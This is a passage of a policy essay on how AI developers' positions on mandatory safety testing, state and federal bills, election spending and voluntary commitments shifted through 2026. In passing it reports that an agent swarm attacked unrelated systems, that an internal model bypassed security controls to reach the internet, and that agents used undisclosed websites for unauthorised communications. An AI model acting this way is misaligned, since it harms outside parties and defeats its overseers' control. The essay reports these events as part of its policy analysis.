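Politics in Washington had changed more since 2023 than any commercial reason OpenAI had to want licences. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that another party was in power, and Axios (2025) described a dramatic shift in Congress towards little or no regulation. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* included the guess that Altman was trying to represent the business and "fit in with the vibes". OpenAI's lead over its American rivals does not explain the change. Altman told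 the committee that more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, so a company hoping to keep newcomers out had as much reason to want licences as in 2023.

Microsoft's change of position supports that guess. In 2023 the company asked for a regulator to license highly capable models. At the 2025 hearing its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman and warned that pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation". Both companies had dropped their request for licensing by that hearing, which suggests a common cause, but they were not independent because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer.

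OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint restored part of the position Altman had given up. It would make a government test compulsory but give the government no veto, so it did not contradict Altman's answer to Cruz. In a policy agenda the next day, OpenAI (2026) also backed the three state laws.

By September OpenAI sounded more urgent. On September 3, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the company's new model, Astra, before release. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Six days later, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass legislation before it adjourned.

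That statement went beyond the June position in three ways. Lehane said states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted, and OpenAI endorsed four more Californian bills. He also said frontier rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups, although he still gave no threshold. Finally, he said governments should agree on when AI development must slow or stop. On testing, he referred readers back to the blueprint, so CAISI would still be unable to block a model.

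Lehane attributed the change to evidence, citing Astra's capabilities, signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and a call for "extreme caution" from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company had not previously endorsed some of the California bills, and Lehane said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

### Anthropic also asked for less in 2025

Anthropic's 2023 position was close to OpenAI's. Dario Amodei told the Senate that July that new models should have to pass a range of safety tests before public release, including tests by third parties and government security experts. Anthropic was then a small challenger asking for a rule that would delay its own products.

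Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House was milder. It asked the government to keep its AI testing office and develop the expertise to test American and foreign models for national security dangers, but it did not ask for a standard that models would have to pass. In July 2025 the company proposed a transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and would make it illegal to lie about following the frameworks. Anthropic called this an interim step until standards and evaluation methods matured, which it thought could take months or years.

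Methods for testing models had not gotten worse between 2023 and 2025, so their immaturity cannot be the whole reason for asking for less. The new administration had taken office promising to remove barriers to AI, and a disclosure law had a better chance of passing. Anthropic adapted to that political climate but still supported government testing at a time when Altman doubted the need for NIST standards.

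In June 2026 Anthropic said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient", citing Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. That reason fits the new request, because publishing a safety framework does not by itself keep such a model from attackers.

Anthropic's revenue thresholds count against a purely selfish reading. Its 2025 proposal suggested covering companies with revenue of around $100 million a year, while the 2026 framework starts at $500 million. Anthropic exempted more small companies as the duties grew heavier. A company using regulation to keep newcomers out would more likely have done the opposite, although Anthropic may have copied the $500 million figure from California's law.

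### Google came later and from the other direction

Google never asked for a licensing agency. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should each oversee AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from NIST, and it opposed putting a single new agency in charge. In its March 2025 submission, Google asked for a national framework for frontier models that would preempt state laws. It called the disclosure rules then under discussion in the EU overly broad.

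In June 2026, Google proposed FARO, an industry-funded regulator. FARO's first stage is weak, but the proposal was a real change because Google now accepted that frontier models need their own regulatory body. Google proposed it after President Trump had signed an order on early government access, and while Anthropic's Fable was still offline. The company cited advances in cybersecurity and biology, but those had been visible since April. Of the three companies' shifts, Google's is the one politics explains best, because it moved last and only after the administration had begun to intervene.

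Since then, most of the public statements have come from Demis Hassabis rather than Google's policy staff, so they are a less reliable guide to what Google would support in a bill.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei (2026) published the most influential of these statements, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. They would now have plenty to study, and Amodei thought that even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

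Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident in July, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

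The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
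3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Amodei took the idea from banking, where some regulators place supervisors inside banks.

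Testing before release comes up again in the third step. ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The most feasible would be a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Mutual testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time that day and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

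OpenAI was already moving in this direction before Amodei's essay, though the speed of the replies makes the essay look like the cause. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Altman and other leaders had expressed support for pacing in July, when employees of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Lehane appealed for mandatory rules three days before the essay. The essay gave other developers something specific to endorse.

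Political pressure was building too. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, publicly warning of the danger to humanity. The midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal.

Critics saw a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A leading company gains if everyone slows by the same proportion, because the companies then stay in the same order.

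That argument depends on the kind of limit. If the rule caps how capable models may become, it holds back the leader first and lets the others catch up. Musk's quick endorsement could then be as self-interested as Amodei's proposal. Either man's company could expect to gain while the design remained vague, so their agreement is weak evidence of their motives.

### Four statements on ChatGPT's anniversary

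The next round of statements came on 30 November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that the top laboratories had spoken out within hours of one another.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to VandeHei and Allen, the law would let the government block training as well as releases. The most specific element was a 60-to-90-day pause before a new model could help develop the next one.

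This pause applies only to internal use, which the company plans of June and July left almost unrestricted. It also limits the pace of development. If each generation of models must wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast training becomes, or six with a 60-day wait.

Anthropic will try a version of this itself, but with a 14-day wait, which would permit 26 generations a year and so hardly limits anything at present. Alone, the company accepts only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if a law bound everyone. The game between two laboratories predicts roughly this gap, and VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei making the same point: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

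Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to an incident. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.

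Amodei had also become less willing to let federal law override state laws. In June, Anthropic would have accepted a strong federal law that displaced state rules on the same functions. In November, Lotz reported, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

Later that day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, issued the company's statement, which proposed two principles. Limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people should evolve over time, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. The second principle is closer to the 2023 licence than anything OpenAI had proposed since, but whether it would actually hold developers back depends on who judges the proof, which the principle doesn't specify. *People must remain in control of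 the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the statement a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition on the grounds that it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts more emphasis on the race to the bottom. The two companies agree about slowing down, but they do not agree that rivalry is the problem.

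Hassabis said less, but endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation".

Anthropic's situation had changed since September. Its shares had begun trading earlier in November, so the statement could no longer help the sale. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic was also under attack from former allies. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares were first traded. VandeHei and Allen recalled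 earlier Axios reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

### Competition, politics or evidence?

The table sets each shift beside the other changes of the time. The last column is a judgement about which explanation fits best.

| Shift | What else was changing | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops licensing, March to May 2025 | New administration; DeepSeek's release in January; OpenAI still ahead in users | Politics, then Chinese competition |
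| Anthropic settles for transparency, 2025 | New administration; test methods no worse than in 2023 | Politics |
| OpenAI and Anthropic ask for compulsory outside checks, June 2026 | Mythos Preview; a White House newly worried about cyberattack; state laws in place or on the way | Evidence and politics |
| Google accepts a new regulator, June 2026 | Executive order; Fable offline | Politics |
| OpenAI presses Congress to act, 9 September 2026 | Astra; the Hugging Face incident; alarm among staff and voters; coming elections | Evidence and politics |
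| Anthropic calls for pacing, 12 September 2026 | The same, plus Anthropic's lead and planned share sale; Kimi K3 in July | Evidence, though competition fits too |
| Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits on development, 30 November 2026 | Elections over and power about to shift in Congress; Anthropic's shares trading; criticism from safety researchers | Unclear |

After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, the American companies asked for less regulation. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026, which should have made any delay look more dangerous, yet within two months the companies were asking for more regulation. So a strong Chinese rival is not enough on its own to make them seek deregulation. By 2026 the administration was also restricting models itself, and the models could do more harm.

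Competition with China still limits how much the companies will offer. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since "unpaced" Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If Kimi K3 really is a few months behind, they can slow down by only a few months, far short of the extra year or two Amodei would like.

The evidence explanation also has a weakness, because the companies themselves report much of the evidence. But the Hugging Face incident embarrassed OpenAI, and no company would choose it as publicity. Lotz reported that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls to reach the internet. Both events were damaging to disclose, and they came shortly before or during the strongest statements.

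### Do rivals bid each other up?

Amodei holds that competition can improve safety as well as erode it, and calls the improving effect a "race to the top". Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and once a few have, "other companies become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure.

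The mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers matter a lot to these companies. In the earlier example of two laboratories, skipping tests while the rival tested earned 10 instead of 8. If skipping tests also drove away staff worth more than 2, testing would be the better choice. But the account comes from the person with the most to gain from it, who names neither the practices nor the companies. The mechanism should also work better for practices that are visible and easy to adopt than for a three-month delay.

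Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of rivals pushing each other toward stronger commitments. Anthropic made a specific promise, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He went a little further, saying OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. David Sacks had dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government, which gave both a reason to show they were serious.

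The other apparent cases of developers responding to rivals are weaker. Anthropic's framework came eight days after OpenAI's blueprint and asked for stronger enforcement, but eight days is too little time to write a detailed legal proposal in reply. Hassabis's plan went beyond Google's own paper, but going further than his own company is hardly a response to a competitor. In November Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period and OpenAI proposed something else. VandeHei and Allen name no rival that matched Anthropic's waiting period.

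The statements contain even less evidence that competition among American companies weakened their positions. In 2025 OpenAI justified lighter rules by citing China, not Anthropic or Google. However, public statements are a poor test, because a company under pressure from a domestic rival would be more likely to shorten its tests quietly than to tell a Senate committee about it. Any effect of domestic rivalry should therefore appear in what companies do before it appears in their testimony.

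The companies' statements are too few and too closely linked to settle statistically whether rivalry changed their positions. They come from three companies and fall into about three episodes: the retreat of 2025, the plans of June and July 2026, and the appeals of that autumn. Within each episode the companies were watching one another, talking to the same officials and often speaking on the same day, so their statements are not independent. At least five possible causes also changed over the same period. Politics explains the retreat better than domestic rivalry does, because OpenAI dropped its request even though it kept its lead. In autumn 2026, new evidence, elections and Anthropic's commercial position all pushed in the same direction, and their effects cannot be separated using the statements alone.

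## What did the companies do when testing bills were on the table?

How companies respond to bills shows what rules they will accept, which may differ from what they publicly say they want. Since 2024 AI developers have faced several major state bills, repeated attempts in Congress to override state law, a detailed federal bill and a European code. Some companies and their executives have also begun to fund the election campaigns of lawmakers who vote on such bills.

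### SB 1047 would have banned the release of dangerous models

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

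Under the bill, developers would have run the tests themselves, so outsiders would have had a smaller role than in most of the companies' 2026 plans. But the bill would have set a legal limit on releases regardless of a company's own safety framework, which no US law does today.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing open models, because they might be held responsible for what other people did with them. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation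 but opposed it now that there was an actual bill.

OpenAI could reply that Altman had asked for a federal licence in 2023, not a Californian one. That defence became much weaker in May 2025, when Altman rejected "heavy-handed" prior approval in testimony to the Senate.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its main request was that the state not punish a company for inadequate precautions unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Under its proposal, companies would write their own safety plans, and a court would judge a plan's quality after a disaster. Anthropic also wanted Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should leave companies free to find out.

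That is a reasonable argument for flexible rules, but it relies on liability to deter companies. A company can lose no more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Liability may not deter a company at all if it expects to get away with a risky release.

In August, Wiener removed the agency from the bill and narrowed the penalties. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill.

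Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even when they did simple tasks, and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward*.

In the earlier example of two laboratories, each would accept a costly test if its rival had to take it too. SB 1047 would have applied to every large developer doing business in California, so OpenAI's opposition in 2024 is evidence against the idea that it was only waiting for a rule that bound everyone. Anthropic's amendment also weakened the part of the bill that would have made it expensive to skip precautions.

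### SB 53 and RAISE won support after they became weaker

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. Its "trust but verify" approach came from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, as Ziosi and colleagues note. One version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that clause in early September 2025. A few days later, on 8 September, Anthropic endorsed the bill, which by then did not require outside evaluators. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the clause removed, and the company called for outside evaluators in its own 2026 framework.

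OpenAI and Meta both lobbied against SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have let a company meet its duties under state law through agreements it had entered voluntarily. After Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules.

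A year later, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI has supported the law since it passed, but his statement is misleading about what the company did before then, when its support could have made a difference.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised the first version, which banned dangerous releases, as too broad, and Anthropic took no formal position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace its strictest parts with provisions close to those of SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it, while asking for a federal law.

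Legislators usually soften a bill to win over its opponents, so support that arrives after the amendments is a normal result of negotiation. But in both states the legislators gave up the parts that would have done most to put outside checks on a model or restrict its release.

### Illinois, and four more Californian bills

OpenAI supported a stronger law in Illinois, SB 315, which includes the kind of independent audit that California had dropped. It backed the three state laws in its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, around the time the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 and before the governor signed it in July. It also supports independent audits in a bill that Massachusetts is considering.

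OpenAI had a strategic reason to do so. In July Lehane wrote that states could create a de facto national standard by passing laws that "mirror one another", and that Congress could later adopt that standard. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Lehane warned states against adding further requirements, and against technical reviews "better handled by federal experts" with access to classified systems.

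Eight weeks later, on 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills that added further requirements:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 covers the registration, independence and accountability of AI auditors.
- SB 1119 concerns chatbots used by children and teenagers, and includes independent audits.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic genes to screen orders, as a defence against biological weapons.

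Lehane did not say which of these bills OpenAI had not previously endorsed. OpenAI still preferred a federal requirement for technical assessments but accepted that California could "help establish the rules of the road" in the meantime.

The change was real, but it came after all four bills had passed the legislature. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), so OpenAI's endorsement can have done little to help them. It also came during a scandal, just after Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communications.

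OpenAI also says it asked California to go further by requiring companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI itself after the Hugging Face incident.

### Europe's code split the companies differently

The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which contains the commitments on independent evaluators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

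Signing the code is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because the AI Act requires companies to evaluate models whether or not they sign. Google signed while complaining that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development, and Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the requirement. xAI's choice is more informative, because it accepted the code's commitments on safety testing and rejected the rest.

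### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace the state laws. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in March. Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*, calling it too blunt and proposing a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

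Republicans tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that failed too, President Trump signed an order in December directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. But by June 2026 states were "increasingly" passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

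The moratorium is one of the clearest tests of the companies' positions because it offered them relief from state rules without imposing federal duties. Anthropic publicly opposed it. The companies that lobbied for it were asking for less regulation, even if they might later accept some rules as part of a package.

The next attempt, a draft of the Great American AI Act, did include duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released it on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The 269-page draft would have required transparency and outside audits and preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*,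 2026).

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). OpenAI was more favourable, and in July Lehane called many of the draft's provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support".

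### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after the draft, the same two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925. It narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing, according to *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but expected passing it to be a "heavy lift". The release quotes about a dozen supporters, mostly from think tanks and advocacy groups, and no AI developers.

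The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

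The verifier would have continuing access to the company's records, staff and systems. It would assess whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for models used only internally, and report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

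Rubio-Licht reported on 15 September, citing Politico, that OpenAI was backing the bill and described it as a requirement to "embed outside evaluators" in the development process. The bill does not use the word "embed", but the access it would give is close to what Amodei had proposed three days earlier.

By supporting the bill, OpenAI accepted less testing before release and more government power over dangerous models than it had asked for in its own blueprint. The bill contains no government test before release. A developer would publish its test results before or when it released the model, and the verifier would report on a separate schedule. However, the Secretary could stop a release, a power that OpenAI had refused to give CAISI in June.

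OpenAI also supported this bill after its sponsors had made it stricter, unlike with SB 53 and RAISE. The endorsement came eight weeks after the bill was introduced, but well before any House vote.

The bill counts precautions as "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if it were quite dangerous, and verifiers would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

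The penalties are heavier than California's because they accumulate. A very large developer that refused to hire a verifier could owe up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example of two laboratories, with one unit of profit worth $100 million, the penalty had to exceed $300 million to make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. At that rate, the daily fines would take 300 days to reach $300 million. A company that ignored an emergency order could owe $10 million a day, which would add up to the same amount in 30 days. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

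Another clause covers sudden orders like the one that took Anthropic's Fable off the market. To restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, the government would have to use the bill's procedure, which involves a written explanation, a hearing and eventually a court. An initial order would last at most 45 days. This gives developers a good reason to support the bill even if they dislike the audits. However, an official might still avoid the procedure by basing an export restriction on another ground, such as foreign policy.

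The preemption clause could block state rules before the federal ones take effect. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It doesn't define "new", and unlike the June draft it sets no end date. If Trump signed it on 1 January 2027, preemption would start that day, but companies would not need to publish a federal safety framework until 1 January 2028. The Commerce Department would have until 30 June 2027 to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If it licensed the first verifier that October, the largest companies would have until October 2028 to hire one.

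If a court decided that "new" covered existing state laws, California's duties could disappear a year before the federal ones began. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, asked the sponsors to delay preemption until the federal replacements are ready. The bill's supporters read it more narrowly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws.

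Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still pending in early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Who paid for the election campaigns?

The largest AI election fund is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and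 his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future their own money, not OpenAI's. The group spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. So OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign against Bores, while OpenAI says it supports the act. Altman isn't responsible for how a colleague spends private money, but legislators could fairly wonder which position to believe. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

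A rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. It said it gave the money because large sums were already going to groups that opposed AI safeguards. The restriction matters legally but may matter less in practice, since the gift can free up the group's other money for campaigns.

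In 2025 Meta set up two committees for state elections, one for California and one for the rest of the country. By February 2026 it had committed about $65 million of corporate money to them and related groups. Meta said that inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation. State elections were a well-chosen target because state legislatures have passed all the frontier AI laws in the United States.

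Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, a total that excludes state races. More than a quarter went to the Bores primary. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks in that race, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. The table shows the main federal races in which either network took part, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

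| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
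| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

These results are weak evidence of what voters think of testing. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million on Bores's race, but Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety and wanted regulation. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost in November, when their party did badly. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

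### Did support in principle predict support for a bill?

The table below leaves out companies whose position on a bill is unclear. "Changed" includes companies that began to support a bill only after it had been softened or passed.

| Measure | Supported | Opposed | Changed or qualified | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Musk (xAI) | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic | Vetoed in September 2024 |
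| SB 53 | Anthropic | | Meta, OpenAI | In force |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | | Removed by the Senate |
| RAISE Act | | | Anthropic, OpenAI | In force from January 2027 |
| SB 315 | OpenAI | | | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | | | OpenAI | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | | | Pending in the House |
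| EU Code of Practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Meta | xAI, safety chapter only | In use |

In 2024, companies' support in principle for mandatory testing was a poor predictor of how they responded to a bill requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Senate in 2023 that models should have to pass safety tests before release. When California considered a bill that required testing and forbade dangerous releases, OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement before giving it cautious approval. Google also opposed the bill, but it had never asked for such a law.

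The strength of a bill was a better guide to whether the companies would support it. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed RAISE only after its ban on dangerous releases was removed, and OpenAI came to support SB 53 only after it became law. Anthropic's record is somewhat better than its rivals', because it endorsed SB 53 before the final vote and opposed a moratorium that would have freed it from state rules.

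OpenAI's support for SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act suggests that it will now accept outside audits and even a power to suspend models. But in June, OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's essay both called for making companies wait for an outsider's test before releasing a model. Neither measure would require that. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would, so the companies' responses to those two bills will better show whether they meant what they proposed.

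## Have the companies kept the testing promises they made voluntarily?

Until Congress takes up the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act, the companies' record on voluntary promises is the next best evidence of how they would treat mandatory testing. Since 2023 the main developers have promised governments that they would test models before release, and most have written more detailed promises into their own safety frameworks. For most of that time no regulator could punish a company for breaking these promises, so the record shows what companies do when testing becomes inconvenient.

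### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to have employees and outsiders attack new models to find dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The second was to share information about risks with governments and other companies. The sixth was to publish reports on each model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results.

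The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a dangerous model untested without breaking its promise, as long as a competitor's model was more powerful. The September text instead compared each new model with the same company's previous best. Neither version specified how much testing was enough.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. Sixteen companies signed them in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework explaining this.

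The Seoul commitments were weaker on outside testing. Companies had to consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain any role outsiders played. The promise to stop also depended on thresholds that each company set for itself and could later change.

### How well did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red teaming, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

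| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
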